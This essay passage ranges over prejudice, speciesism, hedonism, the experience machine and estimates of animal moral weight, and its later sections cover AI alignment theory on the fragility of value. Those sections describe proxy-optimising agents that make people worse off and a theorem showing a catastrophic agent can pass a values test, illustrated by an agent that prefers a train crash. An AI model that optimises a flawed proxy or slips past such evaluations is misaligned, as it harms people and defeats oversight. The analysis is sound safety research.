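But many people stay hostile to a group after their reason for it has been disproved. In 1916, after antisemites had accused German Jews of avoiding the front, the Prussian War Ministry ordered a count of Jewish soldiers but did not publish the results. About 100,000 German Jews served in the war and about 12,000 died, yet people kept repeating the accusation. Some of them were probably hostile to Jews first and used the belief to justify it, and such people look for another justification when one fails.

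The argument also assumes that people change their minds because they learn new facts. In a 2008 review of research on contact between groups, the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp found that contact reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by teaching people about the other group. Someone who becomes less racist after making friends with a colleague may therefore have acquired a new concern, not just corrected an old belief.

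Suppose a man knows all the relevant facts and still wants people of another race to suffer. It is more reasonable to admit that race, or hatred of a race, is one of his terminal values than to insist that he must be misinformed or confused. If the critic always insists on that, no possible case could count against the theory. R. M. Hare considered someone like this in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), where he imagined convincing a Nazi that the Nazi himself was Jewish. Hare expected most Nazis to give up their principle at this point. He called anyone who sincerely asked to die with his family a fanatic, whom argument could not move, and he thought fanatics were rare. But a Nazi who backs down might only be afraid for himself and his children, so his backing down tells us little about what he had wanted for everyone else.

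The critic's opponent in the thread denied that racists could be mistaken about what they want. A racist wants what a racist wants, and if he later wants something else, his values have changed but not become more correct. On this view, one utility function can differ from another but can't be wrong. This is true of the formalism, which takes an agent's preferences as given. It is less clearly true of people, who may misjudge their own values, as someone does who pursues wealth for years and finds that they wanted their father's approval. (Whether people have one definite utility function to misjudge is a further question.)

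People who accept the opponent's view can still call the racist's values cruel and stop him from acting on them, without claiming that he is mistaken about what he values. But they will need moral arguments to condemn him. A reader of Gloor's *Arguments Against Speciesism* proposed that any judgement about which of two beings matters more must rest on evidence, since otherwise people could defend racism. Another reader replied that someone whose standard is that long noses are better than short ones can gather excellent evidence with a ruler. Evidence can show that race is a bad proxy for intelligence or honesty, but not that it is wrong to value race itself.

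### Group averages and individuals

A third way of using groups doesn't depend on loyalty or false beliefs. Gloor imagines that women have less spatial imagination than men on average, and that the head of an architecture firm therefore throws away a brilliant woman's application. Rejecting her doesn't help the firm, even if the assumption about averages is true.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that skill at design follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 50 for men and 46 for women and a standard deviation of 10. (These numbers are invented.) A reviewer's score for one project equals the architect's skill plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of an architect's skill is then the average of all her project scores and one extra score equal to her group's average. So the group average counts for exactly as much as one project.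 If an applicant's projects score 70 on average, the estimates are:

| Projects reviewed | Estimate for a woman | Estimate for a man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 68 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 69.08 | 69.23 | 0.15 |

When the firm can look at 25 projects, the applicant's sex makes almost no difference to her estimated skill. A man whose 25 projects averaged 65 would have an estimated skill of 64.4, so the firm would lose more estimated skill by choosing him over her than the whole gap between the groups.

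The group average helps a little when the firm knows nothing else. Many countries forbid employers to use it even then, partly because doing so penalizes individuals for facts about other people, and partly because it can perpetuate the gap between groups. If firms turn women away, fewer women will train as architects.

Gloor offers the example to people who want to protect all humans because humans are intelligent on average. His talking pig, described earlier, corresponds to the brilliant applicant. He asks whether we would keep her out of school because of her snout or her DNA. If the average for pigs is only evidence about her mind, one conversation with her should override it.

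The same reasoning applies to a man with late-stage dementia. If the human average is only evidence of what his mind is like, direct evidence should override it, and he would lose the protection that the average was supposed to give him. To protect him, a defender has to say that the average matters in itself, however much we know about the individual, which brings back the problem of the talking pig. The defender must also explain why species is the right group to average over. The man also belongs to the group of people with dementia, whose average is low, and Gloor asks why we shouldn't group people by skin colour, weight or height instead.

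### Potential friends

In another LessWrong debate about animals, one participant proposed that what matters is whether a being could in principle take part in human society, a criterion that doesn't depend on species or averages. They used "human" to mean "potential friend", which could include our distant descendants, a sufficiently intelligent AI and perhaps dolphins, but not fish. They arrived at this by noticing that their gut feeling was to care about people in comas but not about fish.

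The words "in principle" are essential because a rule that counted only those who already took part in society would have rewarded lawmakers for shutting people out. Several American states, for example, once made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. The proposer also used these words to cover people who are in a coma or too antisocial to live with others. Such a person could take part if the world were slightly different, while a fish couldn't even if the world were quite different.

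A critic asked about a fish whose brain implant let it talk with people. The proposer was tempted to say that the implant would then matter and the fish would not. The critic replied that there may be no fact about where an animal ends and its implant begins, and that engineers could in principle produce a long series of fish, each slightly easier to make sociable than the last. Another participant asked whether a species would start to matter if we changed ourselves so that we could get along with it. If it would, the criterion depends as much on us as on the species.

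The critic raised a similar problem with intelligent aliens, imagining a species whose members cooperate well with each other but find humans too irritating to live with. The proposer answered that we could still trade with them if they were intelligent enough. The critic replied that torturing them would be wrong even if trade were impossible. Customs might also keep two human societies apart. The proposer could say that anyone from one society could have grown up in the other. The critic objected that a bigot could use the same reasoning to favor a smaller group, such as people of one culture or ideology, and asked why the group should be all of humanity.

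The proposer also appealed to the complexity of value. Human morality is not simple, and "everything that feels pain matters" is a very simple rule, so a more complicated condition that fitted their intuitions better seemed more likely to be right. The critic agreed that value is complex but said this is a reason to be less confident in every theory, including complicated ones. Storms are complicated too, but it is still better to model them by starting simple and adding detail where the model fails than by adding detail at random.

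The critic's best argument is about infants. The proposer can count them as potential friends, since most will grow up to talk, trade and keep secrets. But someone who had never heard that babies grow into adults would still feel sorry for one crying in pain, and would still have a good reason not to hurt it. The critic concluded that we have relationships of care as well as of friendship and cooperation, and that care doesn't require the other party to be able to join a society. The proposer called this a good point and said they would have to think about it.

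Another participant worried that if beings can matter in many ways and to different degrees, people may start ranking each other, as Aristotle did when he argued that some humans were natural slaves. A single standard can also go wrong, by leaving some beings out altogether. The participant didn't know which mistake was worse, but denied that allowing degrees was clearly safer. Ranking people is a real danger, but someone can have several reasons to care about a person without adding them up into a rank. A nurse can keep her promises to patients who understand them and relieve the pain of patients who don't, without deciding which patients matter more.

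## Happiness and the capacity to suffer

Singer, Gloor and most others who reject intelligence and species as the basis for moral concern use sentience instead. Of the features on Gloor's list, sentience most plausibly explains why it is wrong to torture an infant, a person with dementia or a pig. But "sentience" is also a single word offered as the answer to a hard question, and people use it to make two different claims.

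One claim is that a being matters for its own sake only if it is sentient, meaning that it can feel. Another, *hedonism*, is that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second if they think truth, freedom or friendship is also good in itself for sentient beings. The first claim doesn't specify what to maximise, so it can't be a fake utility function.

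The capacity to suffer could still be the wrong test of which beings matter. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who see colours, think and pursue goals but never feel anything as pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to get to work an hour sooner. If he is right, having any experience at all is what matters, and the capacity to suffer is only a proxy for that. Some philosophers reply that an unconscious robot doesn't matter because nothing feels good or bad to it, and that the same is true of a Vulcan.

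### The joy of discovery without the discovery

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against hedonism is in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky said he would never take them. Stock replied that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science, and seemed surprised that this did not change Yudkowsky's mind.

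Hedonists often point out that discovery makes people happy. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that people can want one thing for several reasons. A blogger with a headache may take ibuprofen both to feel better and to finish a post. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only result that gives anyone a reason to act, not just that it is always the most important one.

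The pills would give Yudkowsky the joy of discovery without the discovery, and he wants both. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screensaver that nobody ever saw, and he can't think of anything he values that doesn't involve someone's experience. But he also wouldn't enter a simulated world and fall in love with a mindless imitation of a person, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was a simulation. He cares whether people reach a happy future by their own efforts or because a hidden power arranged it for them. So he nearly accepts that only beings with experiences matter, but he rejects the view that only their happiness matters.

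This is the test by a better strategy, and the pill is that strategy. Yudkowsky's refusal to take it shows that he values things other than happiness, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of someone who would take it.

### Filling the universe with pleasure

One participant in the 2012 LessWrong discussion about animals probably would have taken it. They had never seen a value that couldn't be reduced to happiness. They said that finding the whitest grain in a pile of sand is a worthless discovery, because the search is boring and the result helps nobody. An opponent answered that someone who cared only about happiness would want whatever produced the most of it, such as keeping everyone on heroin for ever. The hedonist agreed that if discovery isn't the best way to produce happiness, people should do something else.

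The opponent had also asked about filling the universe with *orgasmium*, an imaginary material arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. This would presumably mean taking people apart, since a human brain spends most of its energy on things other than pleasure. The hedonist answered "Probably", but wanted to recruit many of the world's best thinkers to consider it first.

This answer shows that the hedonist does not hold a fake utility function, because they had considered the maximum and still more or less wanted it. The admirer of complexity in the first section was tacitly relying on the value of a mother's love, whereas this hedonist would give up that love. Yudkowsky can still say that the hedonist values the wrong thing, but not that they misdescribe what they value.

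The word "probably" leaves some room for doubt. If the thinkers reported that a universe of orgasmium would contain the most happiness possible but would be pointless, a hedonist who changed their mind on hearing this would have been using a standard other than happiness all along. A LessWrong reader put a smaller test to someone else who valued only happiness. It involves a dementia that will make you slightly happier in five years' time and nobody else less happy, which a hedonist ought to look forward to.

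In a discussion titled *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, one commenter points out that most people would fight anyone who tried to replace humanity with a species that had 7% more welfare. A hedonist can answer that the fighting would cause misery, so it is better to leave people alone. The commenter compares this to a paperclip maximiser that promises not to turn humans into paperclips because it is afraid they would resist. That promise would give humans little protection once they could no longer resist.

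### The case for hedonism

Philosophers have better arguments for hedonism than that no exceptions come to mind. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people praise freedom, knowledge and beauty roughly in proportion to the happiness these bring, and begin to doubt their value when they bring misery. That seems broadly true, but we would expect the same if people valued happiness and freedom separately and would trade one for the other.

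In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp tries to explain why so many people think accomplishment matters in itself. People who aim directly at their own happiness often fail to get it, while people who care about their work for its own sake end up happier. We might therefore have learned to value accomplishment for itself even if only the enjoyment mattered. But evolution could also explain why pleasure seems good, whether or not it is, so Crisp needs some reason to trust that judgement more than the one about accomplishment.

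Neil Sinhababu offers one in what he calls the epistemic argument for hedonism, which goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree so much about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable.
2. Looking inward is a reliable way to learn what our own experiences are like.
3. By looking inward, we can tell that pleasure is good.
4. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good and stop relying on the others.

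The third step is the doubtful one. Someone laughing at a joke can certainly tell that it feels good, but it is less clear that they can tell, just by paying attention to the feeling, that everyone has a reason to bring about more of it. And if the argument works, it removes our grounds for believing that friendship is good in itself, but doesn't show that it isn't.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the most famous argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his thought experiment, neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You can choose your experiences in advance from a large library, and in the tank you won't know that they aren't real. Others can plug in too if they want, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse. He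 suggested that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or clever.

Later experiments suggest that people also refuse for other reasons. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. He found that 46% chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco. If the students had cared only about living in the real world, far more should have left. Many seem to have preferred the life they knew. The same preference biases answers to Nozick's original case, because entering the machine means giving up a familiar life.

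Dan Weijers (2014) found that about 84% of participants refused Nozick's original offer, but that many did so for reasons Nozick had tried to rule out, such as fear that the machine would break. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which would be better for the stranger from now on. This time, 55% chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, much like Stock's, and found that people were more willing to take the pill than to enter the machine.

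These results weaken the experience machine as evidence that almost everyone rejects hedonism, but they don't show that people are hedonists. A hedonist should be indifferent between two lives that feel the same, yet about half of De Brigard's students would have left the machine without any promise that reality was more pleasant. Some may just have been curious, but many people seem to care about contact with reality, though less than Nozick supposed.

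### Chickens and cows

A hedonist who wants to help animals also has to know which ones have the most happiness or suffering at stake. Nobody can measure this directly, so people use proxies.

In the comments on *Arguments Against Speciesism*, Carl Shulman compared the world's 24 billion chickens with its 1.3 billion cows, using 2013 figures. If each animal counts equally, the chickens matter about 18 times as much as the cows. But in *How are brain mass and neurons distributed*, Shulman uses a brain mass of 442 grams for a cow and 4 grams for a chicken. That gives a total of about 575,000 tonnes for the cows and 96,000 for the chickens, so if animals are weighted by brain mass, the cows matter about six times as much.

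Livestock numbers have grown since then. StudyIQ, an exam-preparation site, gives 25 to 26 billion chickens and about 1.55 billion cattle and buffalo for 2025. The ranking still reverses, but reverses again if we count only neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or its nearest equivalent in birds. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on this question. He estimated that a cow has six times as many of these neurons as a chicken.

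| Each animal counts in proportion to | One cow equals | World totals |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (all count the same) | 1 chicken | chickens lead 16 to 1 |
| brain mass | 110 chickens | cows lead 7 to 1 |
| cortical neurons | 6 chickens | chickens lead 3 to 1 |

Cows come out ahead only if one cow counts for more than about 16 chickens. Brain mass and neuron counts fall on opposite sides of that threshold, partly because birds have small, tightly packed neurons. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, found that hoofed mammals have few neurons in their highly folded cortex. The factor of six is also uncertain, because Alexander couldn't find a neuron count for cows and estimated one from other ruminants of that size, as he explained in a 2019 post. He later marked the post "No longer confident".

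Including other animals changes the ranking again. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* cites an estimate of 230 billion shrimps alive on farms at any time, nine times the number of chickens. Shrimps would rank first if every animal counted equally, but would hardly matter if animals were weighted by brain mass.

What to eat also depends on how much meat each animal provides, and one cow provides far more than one chicken. Alexander calculated that even if a cow matters as much as 20 chickens, someone who switched from eating only chicken to only beef would spare the equivalent of 60 chickens a year.

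### What more neurons might add

A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, a given share of a human's welfare counts about 390 times as much as the same share of a chicken's. Adam Shriver, writing for Rethink Priorities, found three arguments for this view and thinks none of them succeeds.

The first reason is that neuron counts correlate with intelligence, and intelligence with moral weight. Shriver doubts both links, and adds that intelligence can make pain easier to bear. A patient who knows that a procedure will be over in a minute has a comfort that a dog lacks. The second reason is that more neurons produce more intense feelings. Some studies find thicker cortex in people who are more sensitive to pain, but others link greater pain to less brain volume. The third reason is that an animal needs a minimum number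 of neurons for each ability that matters to its welfare. Shriver accepts this, but notes that bees, with very few neurons, play and can recognise by touch an object they have only seen. He thinks it is better to test for such abilities directly and to use neuron counts as one piece of evidence among many.

Another reason for doubt is that people born without a cerebellum are still conscious. The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement and normally contains about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons.

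Shulman argues that a larger brain may contain more suffering because more of its parts can suffer, whether or not the suffering is more intense. When surgeons cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain, each half can apparently have experiences that the other doesn't share. It would be odd if the operation doubled the amount of suffering in the patient's head, so perhaps parts of an intact brain can suffer too. Shulman says this is a reason to raise our estimate for cows rather than lower it for chickens. Even a modest chance that a cow contains a hundred times as much suffering raises the expected amount considerably.

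In *Experience size* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell argues that experiences differ in size as well as intensity. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally intense ache in one, because there is more of it. A fly might feel something as intensely as a person does and still have a smaller experience. Trammell and Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on moral weight, disagree about how bad an ice bath would be for someone with a divided brain. Fischer thinks it would be about 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain, because two subjects each feel nearly the full discomfort. Trammell thinks it would be about 0.99 times as bad, because each subject feels only half the body. Both accept that there are two subjects, but they disagree about how to add up their experience, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this.

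Another candidate is *integrated information*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identified with consciousness. Roughly, a system has a lot of it if the whole contains information that its separate parts do not. Nobody can calculate the amount for a human brain, because there are too many ways to divide a brain into parts. In 2014 Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more of it than a person, even though the grid does nothing that looks like thinking. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. If this measure determined moral weight, the grid would matter more than a person. In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, Luke Muehlhauser doubts that a related kind of unity matters. People with visual agnosia can see but can't put what they see together into recognisable objects, and few of us would say that their experiences count for less.

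### Estimates from behaviour

Rethink Priorities' own estimates rely mostly on behaviour. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) defines an animal's *welfare range* as the difference between the best and worst states it can be in, and expresses this as a fraction of the human range. The team assumed hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. They searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate stronger feelings, such as signs of anxiety or the ability to unlearn a reward. They then combined several models and adjusted for the probability that each animal feels anything.

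The middle estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees, 0.056 for salmon and 0.031 for shrimps. The intervals around them are very wide, running from 0.002 to 0.869 for chickens and from 0 to 1.149 for shrimps. The team gives no figure for cows, but thinks it likely that none of the farmed vertebrates it studied has more than twice the range of any other. If that holds for cows too, chickens lead them by at least eight to one.

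An estimate of 0.332 for chickens means that their best and worst feelings are about a third as intense as a human's. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, since people also live much longer. In an example, Rethink Priorities assumes that hens in cages are half as badly off as they could be, and cage-free hens a quarter. Freeing 12 hens from cages for a year would then do about as much good as giving a person one more year of healthy life. With neuron counts in place of the estimate, it would take about 1,560 hens.

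In one of the clearest critiques, *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, James Brobin (2026) points out that the main model scores each trait as present or absent, so shrimps and bonobos both count as social even though bonobos have much richer social lives. Missing research also lowers an animal's score, which may be why salmon score below bees, a result Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. Someone who listed 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen would probably find larger gaps between species. Fischer agreed with all these limitations and replied that some of the errors make the estimates too low and others too high, that the models are "toy models", and that he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. In *New Open Access Book*, he stands by a more modest claim, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than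 ours.

One of Brobin's readers found that raising each animal's neuron count to the power of 0.188 comes close to the estimates in Fischer's book. A chicken has 1/390 of a human's neurons, which gives it a weight of 0.33 with that exponent and 0.0026 with an exponent of 1. A bee has about a million neurons, and its weight is 0.12 with the first exponent and about one in 86,000 with the second, so people who agree on the neuron count can still disagree about the bee's weight by a factor of 10,000. Changing the proxy can affect the results even more. *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations* uses energy consumption at rest, and often finds that soil microbes or trees have more total welfare than humans.

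### Bees and honey

In 2025 a LessWrong post used Rethink Priorities' numbers to argue that honey is worse than any common meat. It claimed that producing a kilogram of honey takes over 200,000 days of bee life, while a kilogram of chicken takes 23 days of chicken life. It also cited the finding that bees suffer about 7% as intensely as humans by the median, or 15% by the mean. One reader called it approximately insane to add up bee days like this, and wanted at least some weighting by neurons.

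Honey would still look worse than chicken meat if animals were weighted by their number of neurons. A bee has about 1/220 of a chicken's neurons, so 200,000 bee days would equal roughly 900 chicken days, about 40 times the figure for chicken meat. Honey looks much better if kept bees have decent lives, and a hedonist should want more hives if those lives are good on balance. The post denied that kept bees have decent lives, because beekeepers crush some bees and leave others to starve. A beekeeper replied that wild colonies in hollow trees die at least as often. Other readers pointed out that people eat far less honey than chicken.

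Someone else asked whether, if two dozen bees died stinging a person to death, the bees' deaths would be the greater part of the tragedy. At 7% each, the bees would count for 1.7 people. A defender answered that the estimates are about pain, and that death is bad for a person largely because of plans and relationships that a bee doesn't have. That is a fair answer, but a strict hedonist can't use it, because hedonists think a death matters only through the happiness and suffering it prevents or causes.

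A second 2025 post raised the deeper objection that the estimates count equal "amounts" of welfare equally, with no definition of an amount. Its writer thinks feelings in different minds can't be compared objectively, so whether a bee is worth 0.07 humans or a millionth of one is mostly a matter of taste. A reader called this an unfair demand for rigour, since people make other useful forecasts without a complete theory of what they are forecasting. The objection does show that behavioural evidence alone can't set an exchange rate between bee and human welfare, but ignoring bees until there is a better theory sets that rate at zero.

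### Rewarding sensitivity

In the 2012 discussion, the hedonist said that beings with a greater capacity for happiness and suffering have more moral worth. A critic warned that this view could lead people to compete to become more sensitive, and asked whether Stoics or Buddhists who train themselves to suffer less become less important.

The hedonist replied that insulting a Stoic who no longer minds insults does less harm than insulting anyone else. This is a good answer about insults. It uses the capacity to suffer to estimate how much harm an act will do, and any suffering the Stoic did feel would count as much as anyone's. But the rule can still reward people for being easily upset. Suppose two neighbours disagree about loud music and the council sides with whoever would suffer more. The neighbour who has spent years dwelling on the noise would win over the one who has learned to ignore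 it. A council that cared about long-run happiness would notice that its policy was teaching people to be miserable and change it.

That remedy doesn't help with beings who are sensitive by nature. Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more happiness from whatever it consumes than others lose by giving it up. A hedonist who believed in such a creature would have to let it eat everyone if its happiness outweighed the happiness they lost.

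## Lists of values with something missing

Someone who doesn't want everyone sacrificed to a utility monster can add fairness to a list that starts with happiness, then freedom, friendship and whatever else seems to be missing. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that even a long list could go badly wrong if it left out one important thing. This is the fragility of value, which is different from the claim that values are complex, as discussed in the first section.

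His best-known example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values, but without the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would work out which single experience was best and replay it forever. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of discovery or love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything, and one that makes real discoveries but has no experiences. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

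An intelligent mind would not necessarily avoid repetition. Trying new things is useful only until the mind has found something good enough, and after that an efficient mind would stick with what it had found. Humans want some novelty even when they have nothing left to learn from it. The example works best for a mind without serious competition, because a mind with rivals in a changing world would have to keep exploring.

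### Three goods and a budget

A small calculation shows when an omission does harm. Suppose an agent has 30 units of a resource to divide among friendship (x), knowledge (y) and variety (z), and the true value of the result is ln x + ln y + ln z. The natural logarithm, ln, gives each good diminishing returns, so that going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The agent's designers forgot variety, so the agent maximises ln x + ln y. The last two columns show the results if the true value of variety took a different form.

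| Friendship, knowledge, variety | Proxy: ln x + ln y | True value: ln x + ln y + ln z | If variety is worth ln(1 + z) | If true value is x + y + z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 | 6.26 | 30 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 7.00 | 30 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 6.38 | 30 |
| 14.995, 14.995, 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 | 5.43 | 30 |

At first the agent raises true value by cutting variety, because there was more variety than anyone needed. True value peaks when each good gets 10 units, but the proxy keeps rising past that point, so the agent keeps cutting. By the time variety is down to 2.7 units, true value is back where it started. Cutting variety from 2 units to 0.01 then raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true value by more than 5. As variety approaches zero, true value falls without limit.

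If variety is worth ln(1 + z), people like it but can live without it, and they end up slightly worse off than they began. If true value is x + y + z, a unit of friendship makes up for a lost unit of variety, and they lose nothing. So the harm depends on how well more of one good can make up for having none of another. It also depends on the goods competing for the same budget. If variety used none of that budget, or if the agent couldn't gain knowledge without it, the agent would have no reason to get rid of it.

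The sum of the logarithms falls without limit as variety runs out. The product xyz ranks every division of the budget in the same order, but it falls only to zero. The two formulas disagree only about gambles. Under the product, a coin toss between the best division and no variety at all is exactly as good as the starting point of 5, 5 and 20. Under the logarithms, no prize justifies even a tiny risk of losing all variety. Most people have probably never considered which of these views they hold.

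### Forgetting the nose

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that Yudkowsky's examples all set one part of human value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. A face with no nose hardly looks like a face, but we wouldn't conclude that faces are fragile. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but software trained on many photographs almost never leaves it out. Grace says that forgetting boredom is likewise the mistake of someone writing down human values from memory. A system trained on a lot of data would be more likely to value satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy, and she doubts that this would be a disaster.

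The example with three goods supports her. Suppose the agent remembers variety but gives it too little weight. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of logarithms splits its budget among the goods in proportion to their weights. The last column below gives the loss as a percentage of the budget. A loss of 5% leaves people as badly off as if an agent with the right values had lost 5% of its resources.

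| Weight on variety, compared with the correct weight | Units of variety | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.3 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 68% |
| 0% | 0 | everything |

An error of a tenth loses a thousandth of the budget, while leaving variety out loses everything. Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right about this case, but they disagree about which kind of error a powerful agent is likely to have.

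Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection happened to go. If every small difference in values made a future nearly worthless, a future run by other humans would be nearly worthless too.

### What the general argument needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a formal argument that would cover small errors as well as omissions. The closest he has seen is a version of extremal Goodhart, which he states informally:

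1. Two slightly different sets of values can agree fairly well about a limited range of outcomes.
2. A very powerful optimiser searches a much larger range.
3. Over that larger range the agreement breaks down, so a top score on one set of values says nothing about the score on the other.
4. So the best outcome by the wrong values is, on average, only as good as an outcome picked at random.
5. An outcome picked at random, such as a random arrangement of matter, is worthless.

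Carlsmith says the argument needs a much better account of when and why the agreement in step 3 ends. Step 5 also depends on who is judging, since a person who cares only about preventing suffering may not object to a universe of randomly arranged rocks.

Step 4 doesn't fit the three goods well either. If an agent divides the budget at random, with every division equally likely, true value averages 5.7. An agent that has forgotten variety does far worse, because it spends the whole budget on other things. An agent that gives variety 90% of its proper weight does far better than chance. Anyone making the argument would have to say which of these cases is typical.

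Carlsmith's main concern is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy for the future to repeat one perfect experience forever, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly everything of value. A utilitarian who wants the most happiness and one who wants only the least suffering agree about most choices today, but given unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Someone who took the argument completely seriously couldn't even trust their own future self, who might want something slightly different after reading a book.

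Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would make a much better future than a paperclip maximiser. To hold that view consistently, we have to qualify one of the argument's steps or add a claim about humans, for example that most of us would come to agree after enough reflection. He calls that claim a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

### A theorem about omissions

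*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines step 3 in a mathematical model. In the model, resources are limited and human value depends on L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off, whatever state the world starts in.

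The three goods show how this can happen. The agent gains a little from every unit of resources it takes from the forgotten good, so it never has a reason to stop. Each unit lost matters more to people than the last. The conditions have to exclude cases like x + y + z, where people lose nothing. The word "eventually" allows for an early period when the agent does good. The word "fixed" matters too, because if the list could change, people who noticed that variety was disappearing could add it, as long as the agent still let them.

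The philosopher Sven Neth has since objected that these proxies are too narrow a class. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report his argument that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. For example, a designer might remember all three goods and tell the agent to maximise x + y + z, when true value is the sum of their logarithms. If friendship costs even 1% less than the others, the agent will spend the whole budget on friendship, leaving people with no knowledge or variety even though its list includes both.

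### Passing a test and still being catastrophic

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of an agent's values must be to keep out the worst agents. In their setup, researchers train an agent, test how closely its values match human values, and let it optimise the world if it passes.

In their model, humans give a state of the world x the value f(x), and the agent gives it the value g(x). An *optimiser* of power k starts with a probability for each state and shifts probability towards states with higher g. At k = 0 it changes nothing, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states whose g is close to the maximum. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if, in that limit, expected human value falls to the lowest possible level for every starting distribution and every such optimiser. They are *η-catastrophic* if expected human value ends up no higher than η.

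Their first model has a finite number of states, and f and g both run from 0 to 1. The test guarantees that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. In their example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls two switches:

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
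| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states, but it ranks the crash highest. One simple optimiser multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, average human value is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and almost 0 at k = 100.

According to the theorem, if humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. To prove this, suppose the agent gives a 1 to the state humans like least and agrees with humans about every other state. It then disagrees with them about only one state, but that is the state it will bring about. If β is any smaller, the test allows no disagreement. A junction with 20 switches has just over a million settings, so a test that allowed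 one error in a million would still let through an agent that wanted the worst setting.

People are safer when they regard more states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent must then be wrong about more states. Suppose that humans regard some states as perfect and their values take at least three levels. A catastrophic agent must overvalue the worst state and undervalue every perfect one, or an optimiser might settle on a perfect state. In a world with 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about 101, so a test that allowed only 100 errors would exclude it.

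The second model is closer to physics. A state is a point in a box with n dimensions, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Both value functions, f and g, are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test draws states from a smooth probability distribution and guarantees that the probability of f and g differing by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic agent passes the test.

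The proof again raises the agent's score for the worst state. It constructs g by first flattening the top and bottom of f slightly, by less than α, so that no ordinary state scores a full 1. It then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the state humans like least, and a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else so that g still covers the whole range. The spike and the dip are narrow enough that the test has a chance below β of landing on either. Only the worst state now scores 1, and a strong enough optimiser will find it.

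This result depends on the test allowing large errors in rare places, so it doesn't prove that safely testing an agent is impossible. Suppose instead that g never differs from f by more than α. The agent's favourite state scores 1 by its own standard, so humans must give it at least 1 − α, and they lose almost nothing however powerful the agent is. "Slightly wrong values" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean small errors about everything, which are harmless in this model, or a large error about one thing, which can be catastrophic even if the values are exactly right about nearly everything else.

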